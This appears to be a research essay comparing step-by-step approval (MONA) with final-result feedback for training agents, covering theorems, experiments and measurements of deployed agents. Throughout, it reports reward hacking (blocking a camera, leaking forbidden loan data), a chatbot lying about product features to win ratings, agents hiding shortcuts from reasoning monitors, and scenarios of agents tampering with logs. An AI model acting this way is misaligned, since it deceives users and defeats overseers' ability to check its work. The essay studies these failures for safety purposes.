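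The third experiment took place on a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 points per step. If it first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole and score twice. If the intended route takes 8 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 20, the scores are 0.92 and 1.80. Agents that optimized over a long enough stretch of the task learned to block the camera. Agents that looked only one step ahead and received accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended.

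### How accurate the approval has to be

In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues also varied the quality of the overseer's foresight. They calculated how well an agent that behaves as intended would do from each position and used that value as the approval, then added random noise to simulate a worse forecaster. They also varied the optimization horizon, the number of steps of reward the agent takes into account. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon covering the whole task is ordinary reinforcement learning.

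With accurate approval, a horizon of 1 was enough, and longer horizons made the hack more likely. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

The scoring rule helps explain why noise matters so much. Moving one step towards the goal instead of one step away changes the value of the agent's position by only 0.02. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the worse of those two moves gets the higher approval about 44 percent of the time. At that noise level, a mistake that loses a full point, such as pushing a box where nobody can retrieve it, would almost never look better than a sound move. With a standard deviation of 0.9, it would about 22 percent of the time. An overseer with poor foresight may therefore still recognise ruinous actions but be nearly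 useless for choosing between two reasonable ones.

Without any approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they avoided the hack better than agents with very noisy approval did.

The safe range of horizons also depended on the hack. In a version with more boxes, Farquhar and colleagues varied how many the agent needed to block the camera. When agents needed more boxes, they learned the hack only at longer horizons. A developer who doesn't know what hacks are possible can't calculate this limit, so Farquhar and colleagues advise a cautious guess.

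Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the grid results using the original team's released data. With a neural network as the agent, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5 percent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent. This confirms what the released data contain but does not independently repeat the full training runs.

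Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned one, which is closer to what a real overseer would have. Two simple classifiers, trained on sample runs, estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of a hack. The approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

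That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of Heath's settings had only one run each. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The result is therefore very little evidence that learned approval is safe, though it is some evidence that good approval is hard to learn.

### Showing people the outcome first

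In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a problem with foresight when they trained chatbots to advise people choosing among three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the user couldn't. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a conversation when it ends. A shopper's rating is then partly a prediction of whether the purchase will turn out well, based on information the chatbot has just supplied.

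Liang and colleagues used a larger language model to play the users and compared its ratings with a measure of true utility. A user who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase failed a stated requirement scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the user paid. If the cheapest television with 8K resolution cost $1,500 and a user who needed 8K paid $1,800 for another, the score was 0.83.

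As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. One model ended with an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average utility of −0.71. Since only unsuitable purchases score below zero, at least 71 percent of its users must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement, and would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot falsely told a customer that two products had the 8K resolution the customer needed.

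In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a world model simulates what happens after the user's decision, such as whether the product meets the requirement, and the user then rates the chatbot with that knowledge. The same chatbot model trained this way had a lower average rating, 0.41, but its average utility was 0.18.

The team then tested chatbots based on another model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people recruited online. Each person worked through a shopping scenario with one of the two chatbots, rated it from 1 to 5, learned whether any purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers then chose whether to keep the product, and the team used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

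| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People initially rated the two chatbots almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had little reason to prefer the one that served people better.

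Even a weak simulator helped, because the model that simulated the outcome did not depend on what the chatbot had told the user. When the small chatbot model also served as the world model, its simulations were less accurate, but utility still reached 0.12. Simulation errors added noise, but the chatbot couldn't increase them by making false claims.

However, the forecasts in this experiment were very easy. The television's resolution was already fixed when the user bought it, so simulating the outcome was closer to looking up a hidden fact than to predicting how a supplier will behave over three months. The experiment provides good evidence about persuasion but little about how far ahead overseers can predict consequences.

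Liang and colleagues also calculate how much an evaluator can miss by seeing only the first N steps of the aftermath. If rewards at each step differ by at most R, the error in comparing two agents is at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, a total reward can vary by 10 points. An evaluator who sees 10 steps could be wrong by up to 3.1 points, and one who sees 50 steps by up to 0.05. The formula holds only if the observed steps are correct, so a simulator would have to stay accurate for all 50. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes would need more adaptable simulations than theirs.

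### Where hindsight brought reward hacking back

Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in the loan task and got the opposite result. After the agent's first step, a frozen model, which training did not change, finished the task, and the score for its decision served as the approval for the agent's step. Although training still covered one step at a time, the agent learned to pass on the forbidden information in a way that affected the frozen model's decision.

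The two results are compatible if a training signal fails where the agent can influence it, whether the overseer relies on foresight or hindsight. The table applies this explanation to the experiments.

| Signal | Direction | What the agent could influence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper's immediate rating | Forward | The shopper's beliefs about the products | Utility fell below zero |
| Shopper's rating after a simulated outcome | Back | The purchase, but not the product's features | Utility rose above zero |
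| Share of the agent's own tests passed | Back | The tests | Hacking |
| Points for boxes in the hole | Back | The camera | Hacking |
| Score for the frozen model's loan decision | Back | What the frozen model read | Hacking |
| Score for tests alone, under MONA | Forward | The tests | No multi-step hacking |

The first five rows fit the explanation, but the last doesn't, because the MONA agent could certainly influence the score for its tests. Any useful reward has to respond to what the agent does. The explanation works better if the danger arises when the agent can raise the signal without doing the job well and training links the higher signal to the actions that caused it. The chatbot could raise its rating by lying about a television. Under MONA, writing trivial tests didn't raise the score the agent was learning from at that step.

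Hindsight can correct a wrong prediction, but it can't add a value that is missing from the measure. In the loan task, the agent didn't falsify any results, and the score for its decision was accurate, since nationality did predict the correct answer in the synthetic data. But the score left out the overseers' wish that the agent not use nationality. The shopping experiment had no such gap, because its measure of utility counted both the requirement and the price.

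Accurate foresight can fail in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how the loan agent will score. Traders might notice the forbidden information and correctly predict a high score, which would lead the overseer to approve the hack.

An overseer who wants to use results should therefore check that the agent can't corrupt the measurement and that the measurement covers what matters. At the lamp firm, the storeroom's own count of cracked shades is harder for the agent to corrupt than the agent's summary of that count, but neither would show that the agent lied to the supplier to get the shades. To test the explanation, researchers could repeat the shopping experiment but give the world model the chatbot's claims. If utility fell again, the benefit would have come from the simulation's independence and not from hindsight itself.

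### Whether approval has a horizon too

MONA counts as process-based supervision because the overseer doesn't wait for results. But the overseer's approval, A₀, is still a forecast of future usefulness. If the lamp firm's owner can't predict how a three-month order will turn out, the owner's approval will be no more reliable than that prediction.

Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to produce the approval, which require different forecasts. In the most cautious version, overseers consider how they would finish the task themselves and whether the proposed action would help. This requires them to predict the world but not the agent, and it limits them to approving plans that they could carry out. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues expect to be right most often, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. The remaining versions use a stronger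 predictor, a simulation or real results, and across them the agent's incentives gradually become those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

The objection is right about how useful the agent will be. If an overseer's approval doesn't predict outcomes at some lead time, the agent can't learn from it which actions turn out well that far ahead. The effect on safety is less direct. If the overseer can't predict consequences more than a week ahead, training gives the agent no incentive to prepare a hack for next month. The agent learns to propose actions that look good now. Its failures should mostly be single actions that an overseer approved by mistake, and the overseer can limit the damage by keeping each action small.

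Small actions also let overseers correct some of their mistakes. In the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah discusses an agent booking a restaurant table. The overseer may wrongly approve a click on the menu but can then approve going back, so the agent is inefficient but still books the table. Shah would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, a small and apparently safe exception to the ban on observed results. Neither measure helps with the three-month glass order.

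An overseer can approve a step without forecasting its consequences in that particular case. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an AI overseer could reward steps that show good reasoning or practical sense. The lamp firm's rule about getting three quotes would work the same way. But if the owner keeps revising such rules based on which ones gave this agent the best results, outcomes will again influence approval.

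Byrnes considered the same scheme in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, before the MONA experiments. Karnofsky (2022) had already proposed a version of it in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, drawing on conversations with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and others. Byrnes compares the agent to an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world will end at that moment and that the boss will then judge the email without sending it. Real employees are never this short-sighted, since even a lazy one knows that next week's meeting will happen.

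Byrnes concludes that the scheme solves its intended problem, because training no longer rewards an agent for gaining power in the real world. The agent would still learn to manipulate its auditors, and its explanations might gradually turn into disinformation on points the auditors can't check. Byrnes considers this much less dangerous than an agent manipulating people into helping it escape.

But Byrnes expects the scheme to greatly reduce performance. Auditors lack the agent's knowledge of the project, so they might have to redo much of the work to audit it fully. The scheme would most hinder actions meant to gather information, since their value depends on what the agent already knows and is hard to explain. Byrnes doubts that such an agent could get anything significant done. MONA's experiments don't settle this, because the tasks were short and the overseer could see nearly everything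 relevant to each step.

Byrnes also sees a risk in approval because it depends on a forecast. To predict what an auditor will approve, an agent has to predict what the auditor expects to happen, which is easier if the agent has its own expectations about the future. Those expectations will often coincide with high rewards, so the agent may come to care about later events even though training never rewards it for them. As long as caring about the future helps it pass the next audit, training will strengthen that concern. The agent and the auditor might not disagree until they face an unfamiliar situation, when a correction could come too late.

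### The pressure to judge by later results

If approval is hard to do well, developers can instead run the agent's work and see what happens. Christiano describes where this could lead in a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay, under the heading *Mechanism 1*. A business with an AI system that writes its software could judge the code before running it, with the help of the system's explanations, or run it and look at resource use and the first hour of user reports. Christiano expects running the code to work better in practice, and increasingly so as the system becomes more capable than its reviewers.

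Training on what happens in the first hour rewards both good code and code that hides problems for an hour. The latter might alter logs, or fake or delete user reports. Weeks later, the business may discover some of these cases by talking to users or noticing that they haven't come back. The natural response is to label those cases as failures and train on them.

The system could then learn not to tamper at all, or it could learn to avoid only the tampering that people would notice within a few weeks. Either would pass the new training. In the second case, the business has extended how far ahead the system has to plan, even though it only wanted someone to write code. Repeating the correction extends this further. Christiano fears that this could continue until the only failures left are ones that people can no longer correct.

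Selection could have this effect even if no system changes its goals. Christiano imagines that 5 percent of systems have long-term goals and behave well for now, while the other 95 percent take short-term opportunities to tamper. If later checks remove 90 percent of the second group, the share with long-term goals rises to 34 percent, and after another such round to 84 percent.

A commenter objected that tampering would hurt the businesses themselves, giving them a strong reason to fix it. Christiano agreed that they would notice, but thought the cheapest fix for a visible problem would often be more of the same training. He put the chance of a significant tampering problem at about 40 percent if developers kept using roughly their current methods, and called the figure a wild guess. The camera experiment gives his argument limited support, since longer optimization horizons made hacking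 more likely, but it didn't test whether training on late discoveries teaches an agent to hide things for longer.

MONA would interrupt this sequence, because results discovered later would never change the reward for earlier actions. But Farquhar and colleagues concede that, almost by definition, an agent trained with MONA earns less measured reward than one trained to maximise that reward. They give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder. An overseer who had to approve each move would have rated it poorly, and the program would probably not have learned it.

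The MONA paper advised against using the method on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and fix their reward hacking. It recommended better monitoring first, but warned that training an agent against a weak monitor can teach the agent to evade it.

How much performance is lost with MONA depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with ideal approval, MONA finds the best possible strategy. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But the agent misses any advantage that the overseer can't foresee. In Go, a program can discover such advantages by playing millions of games with a perfectly reliable score. The lamp firm places too few large glass orders for an agent to learn much from their results, so the firm would probably lose less by relying on the owner's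 approval for them than for its many small orders.

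## Theorems and training results on step-by-step against final-result feedback

An agent can learn more from the lamp firm's many small orders than from its few large ones because the small orders produce more results. It needs more results when luck has a larger effect on each one, and long tasks usually involve more luck than short ones. The agent may therefore learn very little about its decisions along the way from a single grade at the end of a long task. This problem is separate from forecasting, because the overseer waits for the real results and only has to learn from them.

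### How many results it takes

Call one complete attempt at a task an episode. To find out which of two versions of an agent does better on average, a developer needs about

16 × (noise / difference)²

episodes of each version. The noise is the standard deviation of the results from one episode to the next, and the difference is the gap between the two averages. The 16 follows from the usual standards in statistics, a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80 percent chance of detecting one that is.

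Suppose one version of the purchasing agent saves $100 on the glass order, while the cost of any order varies by about $100 by chance. A developer who looks at the glass order alone needs 16 orders from each version to detect the saving. Now suppose the developer sees only the total cost of a month with 100 orders. If the chance variation in each order is independent, the variance of the total is 100 times as large, so the noise is 10 times as large, or $1,000. The saving is still $100, so the developer needs 16 × 10² = 1,600 months from each version. That may be feasible in a simulator, but at the firm it would take 133 years.

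Learning from this feedback now takes 100 times as much data, but it is still possible. It would take more if the same luck affected all the orders. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, point out that the variance can then grow with the square of the number of parts, which here would mean up to 160,000 months. Length is a problem mainly when the difference between the versions is small compared with the noise. If the better version saved $100 on every order, the monthly difference would be $10,000 against independent noise of $1,000, and one month of each version would normally be enough.

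The problem is much bigger when the result is all or nothing. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of completing each step and any failure ruins the task, 35 percent of 10-step episodes succeed, but only about one 100-step episode in 38,000 does. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) calculates how this affects training. With n steps that each succeed with probability p, the signal-to-noise ratio of the training update shrinks as p^(n/2), so the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with n. If the final grade is instead the fraction of steps completed, the ratio shrinks only as 1/√n, so the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to n, as it did for the lamp firm.

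### The theorem and its coverage assumption

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain assumptions, learning from final results is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in the horizon (the number of steps in the task). The number of episodes needed may grow as some power of the number of steps, but not exponentially. Many researchers had expected learning from final results to be fundamentally harder.

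In their setting, the learner has a fixed set of recorded episodes that list every situation and action but give only the sum of each episode's step rewards. The learner estimates the step rewards that best reproduce these totals, much like working out item prices from bills that list the items but show only the total. It can then train on the estimates as if someone had supplied them.

With high probability, the error in the estimated average result of a new policy, or way of choosing actions, is at most a constant times

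H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(M/c) / n).

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded episodes, M is the number of reward models under consideration and c is the chance that the bound fails. The total reward runs from 0 to 1. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given action in a given situation and how often the recorded agent did.

The records must contain every action the new policy would take, in the situations where it would take it, and not too rarely. If the new policy places a trial order during a glass shortage in 30 percent of episodes and the recorded agent did so in 3 percent, C is at least 10. If the recorded agent never did so, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

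The result was surprising because the records need to cover only individual steps, not whole episodes. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and the choices don't affect which situations come up. The recorded agent chose at random, and the new policy always picks one particular option at each step. The new policy is twice as likely as the recorded agent to pick that option at any single step, but 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely to pick the whole sequence. Covering single steps is enough because many episodes pass through the same situation, so the records contain different combinations of beginnings and endings. If the learner credited the wrong steps, its totals for some of those combinations would not match the records.

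A polynomial increase in the data required can still be large. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives a more exact figure for tasks whose total reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. In the worst case, learning from final-result feedback takes H times as much data as learning from step feedback, where H is the number of steps, and no algorithm can avoid this increase. For a 100-step task, that means 100 times as much data.

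### Where the theorem stops helping

If success requires every step to succeed, the final result is a product of the step results rather than a sum. A single failed step makes it zero, and a zero reveals almost nothing about the other steps. Ren and Xie prove that the number of recorded episodes a learner needs can then grow as 2^H, where H is the number of steps, even with good coverage. By their bound, getting reasonably close to the best policy can take about 260,000 episodes for 20 steps and 270 million for 30.

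Learning from final-result feedback can also be hard when tasks are short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that gather their own data. It gives an algorithm whose data requirement grows only polynomially with the number of steps. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which final-result feedback requires exponentially more data than step feedback, where the exponent depends on the number of features that determine the reward.

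The coverage assumption is also hard to meet for language models. Jia and colleagues note that when a situation includes the entire text so far, covering single steps amounts to covering whole episodes. No two long transcripts are the same, so the learner can't easily compare different endings from one situation. A purchasing agent that decides after reading a month of emails has roughly this problem, unless someone can summarise its situation in a few facts, such as stock and cash.

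The theorem also assumes that each recorded total is correct on average. Random mistakes in the accounts cancel out over many episodes, but a bias does not. Suppose one version of the agent costs the firm $100 a month more than the other but records $200 a month in refunds that never arrive. The accounts would show it as $100 a month cheaper, and after 1,600 months the developer would be confident, wrongly, that it was the cheaper version.

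Theorems about learning from results also can't help when there are no results. If shades crack a year after training ends, the training records contain no cracked shades. The developer could use an overseer's predictions instead, but these have to reflect the real difference between the two versions. If the predictions reflect only a tenth of that difference and are as noisy as the results, the developer needs 100 times as many episodes. Beyond the predictability horizon, the predictions reflect none of the difference, so no number of episodes is enough.

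### When step rewards lead to the best final result

Step feedback avoids much of this difficulty but can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state that it teaches the right behaviour exactly when, in every situation, every action that maximises the expected total of the remaining step rewards also maximises the expected final result. This must hold for every such action because, if a good and a bad action tie for the highest total, the agent may choose either.

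An overseer can't check this condition directly without already knowing which actions lead to the best results, so it is more useful for rejecting bad designs. Wu and colleagues warn in particular about scores that depend only on the latest piece of information, since earlier evidence may change the value of an action.

Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step by its advantage works, whereas rewarding it by the final result it is expected to lead to can fail. A step's advantage is the expected result after taking it minus the average result that some reference agent achieves from the same situation.

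For example, suppose results run from 0 to 1 and the reference agent averages 0.5 at the start of the month. If it keeps the old glass supplier, it gets 0.8 whatever it does next. If it switches, it averages 0.3 because it seldom inspects the first crate, but an agent that inspects the crate gets 1.0. If the rewards are expected results, keeping the supplier earns 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, while switching and inspecting earns 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, so training would favour the worse plan. If the rewards are advantages, keeping the supplier earns 0.3 + 0 = 0.3, while switching and inspecting earns −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5. The advantages add up to the final result minus the starting average, so they rank the plans correctly.

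However, a developer typically estimates an advantage by running the task to the end many times from the same situation. This kind of step feedback is a more efficient way to use final results, and it inherits any fault in how the developer measures them.

Fu and colleagues satisfy the condition differently. They use the intermediate results of one worked solution to a problem as checkpoints and reward the agent for each new checkpoint it reaches. An agent that reaches the final answer gets credit for all the checkpoints, including those it skipped. Without that rule, an agent that reached eight checkpoints and then failed could earn more than an agent that found a shortcut to the answer.

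### Early results in mathematics

The first large comparisons used mathematics, where people can agree whether a step is right. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used grade-school word problems. They measured how often final answers were wrong and how often correct answers rested on at least one wrong step. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as step feedback, with less labelling. Getting the reasoning right as well required step feedback or a reward model that imitated it. Overall, they reduced wrong final answers from the previous best of 16.8 percent to 12.7 percent, and faulty reasoning behind correct answers from 14.0 to 3.4 percent.

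Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder, competition-level problems and found that step-by-step feedback also led to more correct final answers. They trained reward models to pick the best of many attempted solutions. A model trained on human verdicts about each step picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of problems, compared with 72.4 percent for one trained on final answers.

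Those two models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison in which a strong reward model replaced the human labellers. Step feedback outperformed final-result feedback at every amount of data. Final-answer checks did worse partly because they accept solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Final-result feedback improved when the strong model graded whole solutions instead, but it still did worse than step feedback. These experiments tested how well a reward model selects finished solutions, and did not use step rewards to train the model that writes them.

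### Long tasks for agents

An agent's action seldom has an agreed right answer. If the lamp firm's agent emails a supplier for a second quote, nobody can mark the email right or wrong as they could a line of algebra. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers who build step-reward models for agents have to estimate from the eventual outcome whether an action was correct.

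Successes can be very scarce at first. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled attempts by a small language model at several long tasks and found that 96.5 percent failed. Common training methods compare a group of attempts at the same task, and 85.6 percent of the groups contained no success at all. Yet 72.2 percent of the actions in failed attempts held useful information, such as whether a command worked or brought the task closer to completion. Before training, the team had a language model write checklists for each type of task. They then rewarded actions that revealed relevant facts or met a requirement, and penalized invalid ones.

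In simulated household tasks that involved cleaning an object, agents trained this way succeeded 92.5 percent of the time. Three standard methods that used only final results reached between 57.1 and 73.9 percent. But two other methods reached 94.8 and 97.6 percent by working out credit for each step from completed attempts. One of them compares the actions taken from the same situation in different attempts. This supports Jia and colleagues' suggestion that any gap between the two kinds of feedback comes largely from the algorithms and not from a lack of information in the results.

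Other experiments also favour step rewards. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis agent trained with them scored 78.73 percent on one test and 64.84 percent on another. It beat an agent trained only on final results, whose reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps as its attempts became less varied. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) combines the final result with a score for each step, which a judge gives after seeing what happened next. It cites earlier work in which a similar combination beat final results alone for agents that operate graphical interfaces, play text games and write code. Human forecasters held accountable for both accuracy and reasoning likewise kept some of the benefits of each. The best design also depends on the model. *The Horizon Gap*, the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, cites a study in which smaller models gained from rewards introduced in stages,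 while larger ones learned faster from simpler step rewards.

Fu and colleagues offer the most direct evidence about length. They trained a small model on generated arithmetic problems whose answers were 8, 16 or 24 steps from the given facts. Every method had the same training budget. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Feedback | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
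| Final answer | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical consistency of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Checkpoints, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Checkpoints, a score per segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Final-answer feedback worked well at 8 steps, but the model learned almost nothing from it at 16. Feedback on whether each segment was logically consistent did even worse, although it is a form of step feedback. A step can be valid and still bring the answer no closer, as when the lamp firm carefully compares suppliers for a part it doesn't need. Feedback on checkpoints worked better because it measured progress towards the answer, but it required a worked solution for each problem. The firm has no such solution for choosing a new supplier.

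### Open-ended writing

Xu and colleagues tested step-by-step feedback on long reports, which can be written in many acceptable ways. A language model scored each paragraph on whether it followed the outline, fit what came before and addressed the question. With the larger of their two Qwen3 models, average quality on a 100-point scale was 35.85 before training, 36.03 after training with one score per document, and 38.84 with one score per paragraph.

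The same evaluator supplied the training scores and the final grades, so the trained model could have learned the evaluator's quirks. But people who ranked the three versions of each report from best (1) to worst (3) put them in the same order as the evaluator did. The average rank was 1.84 with training on paragraph scores, 2.41 with training on document scores and 2.72 without training.

On a smaller model, the team also tried adding up the paragraph scores and applying the sum to the whole document. Quality was 33.42 with a single document score, 34.16 with the summed scores, and 35.61 when each paragraph received its own score. The more detailed scoring therefore helped a little, and assigning each score to its own paragraph helped more. Quality was highest with six segments and fell with eight or ten, perhaps because the documents became less coherent.

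The experiment is good evidence that local scores help a model learn from a long piece of work. But the finished text contained everything that mattered to the evaluator, so the experiment didn't test whether anyone can score a step whose effects come months later.

### Judges who read only the agent's account

Step-by-step feedback requires a judge to score each step, and the judge may mistake activity for progress. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent repeatedly edit a website to increase sign-ups by simulated users, whom the agent could not reach. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56 percent of them.

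In some runs, a stronger model decided whether to keep each change. It read the agent's summary, the complete files and its own earlier verdicts, and had instructions to reject changes by default. It accepted nine changes, four of which reduced sign-ups, and rejected three of the eight that would have increased them. It approved one redesigned page as clean and easy to use, and sign-ups fell by 23.

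The judge's reasons were sensible as general advice about websites, but the judge didn't know how these particular users would respond, so it was in effect forecasting when it judged each step. When Park and Choi gave it a task with a visible checklist, it accepted no useless changes. The approval in MONA would have the same weakness if the overseer relied on general advice that didn't hold in the agent's environment.

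| Who decided whether to keep a change | Sign-ups at the start | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 33.3 | 76.7 |
| The stronger model | 33.3 | 86.7 |
| A check of actual sign-ups | 33.3 | 113.0 |

Each row averages only three runs of six rounds, and the simulated users followed a fixed formula. The experiment also tested decisions about which changes to keep, not training. The check of sign-ups had a weakness too, because it rewarded the agent for removing email verification. The stronger model rejected that change because it would only add unverified accounts.

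### Penalties on written reasoning

Training on an agent's reasons can also make those reasons less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model had become more honest in its work. This fits an earlier finding by Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Park and Choi, that training can teach an agent to get around a monitor that reads only what the agent writes.

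Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An overseer can still read the reasoning and act on it. The risk comes from using the overseer's judgement of the reasoning as a training reward, because the agent can then improve its score by changing what it writes without changing what it does. For example, the lamp firm's owner can stop the glass order if the agent writes that it skipped the breakage terms to save time. But if training penalises the agent for writing this, it may learn to leave out the admission and still skip the terms.

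## Observations of deployed agents: what overseers failed to foresee

How far ahead an overseer has to predict a deployed agent's actions depends on how long the agent works before anyone checks on it and how carefully people check. The most quoted figure for how long agents can work doesn't measure either of these.

### What a 27-hour time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that an agent can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this time horizon is now up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newer and harder tasks, and that it doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

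The 27-hour figure is the time the tasks would take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete, so the figure measures difficulty, not how long an agent works alone. The tasks behind METR's standard measurements are also self-contained. A program can check whether the work succeeded as soon as it ends, and no supplier has had a chance to react to it. In January, METR (2026) noted that none of its tasks involved several rounds of exchange with a person. An agent with a 27-hour horizon might build the lamp firm a new stock system overnight, but the owner can't use that horizon to predict whether the glass will crack in month seven.

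The time horizon doesn't show how predictable the agent's success is. METR gives the example of an agent running on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An overseer who knew only that half of the runs succeed would forecast 50 percent every time, for a Brier score of 0.25. One who also knew the agent's success rate on each task, which the time horizon doesn't include, would be certain about two thirds of the runs and score no worse than 0.083, a skill of at least 0.67.

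The estimates are also imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could raise or lower individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would change a 27-hour horizon to about 12 or 62 hours.

Agents need human help sooner on messier work. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80 percent reliability, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores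 are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data imply, and 41 times as long as Google's imply. The comparison is rough because people sometimes intervene when an agent is not failing. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on those. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

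### How long agents run before someone steps in

Most stretches of unsupervised work are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. Only the longest stretches had grown much. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. These data cover one company's product, used overwhelmingly for software, and are now almost a year old.

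More recent figures suggest that people are giving agents bigger jobs. By May 2026, 70.2 percent of a sample of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had made at least one request that OpenAI estimated would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6 percent had made one estimated at more than eight hours. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that the sample was a random 0.1 percent of individual users and that a model estimated the task lengths. OpenAI also found that the heaviest 1 percent of daily users among its own staff regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day across several simultaneous agents. Someone who watched one of those agents for eight hours would see about 13 percent of that work.

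The nearest overseer is often another agent. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed one night in which agents built 11 features for a phone app in 14.6 hours. A managing agent approved each plan, two AI reviewers checked each change, and the manager merged it. The model was working for only 26 percent of that time, so the length of a run is a poor guide to how much an agent has done and a worse guide to how far the effects reach. For example, an agent can send an email that loses a customer during a 45-second turn.

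To estimate how many agent actions are irreversible, Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls, which are actions that agents take through software, from businesses using its models. About 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way. If every action had the same 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of taking at least one irreversible action.

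The 0.8 percent figure is somewhat doubtful. Nobody checked most of the classifications by hand, some of the actions were probably simulations, and Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none. More fundamentally, Anthropic could not link these calls into sessions, so it judged each action alone. Each of the lamp firm's steps towards the glass order might count as reversible until the old supplier withdraws its discount, and a sample of single actions can't show that sequence. Human involvement was also less common on harder work, appearing in some form in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones.

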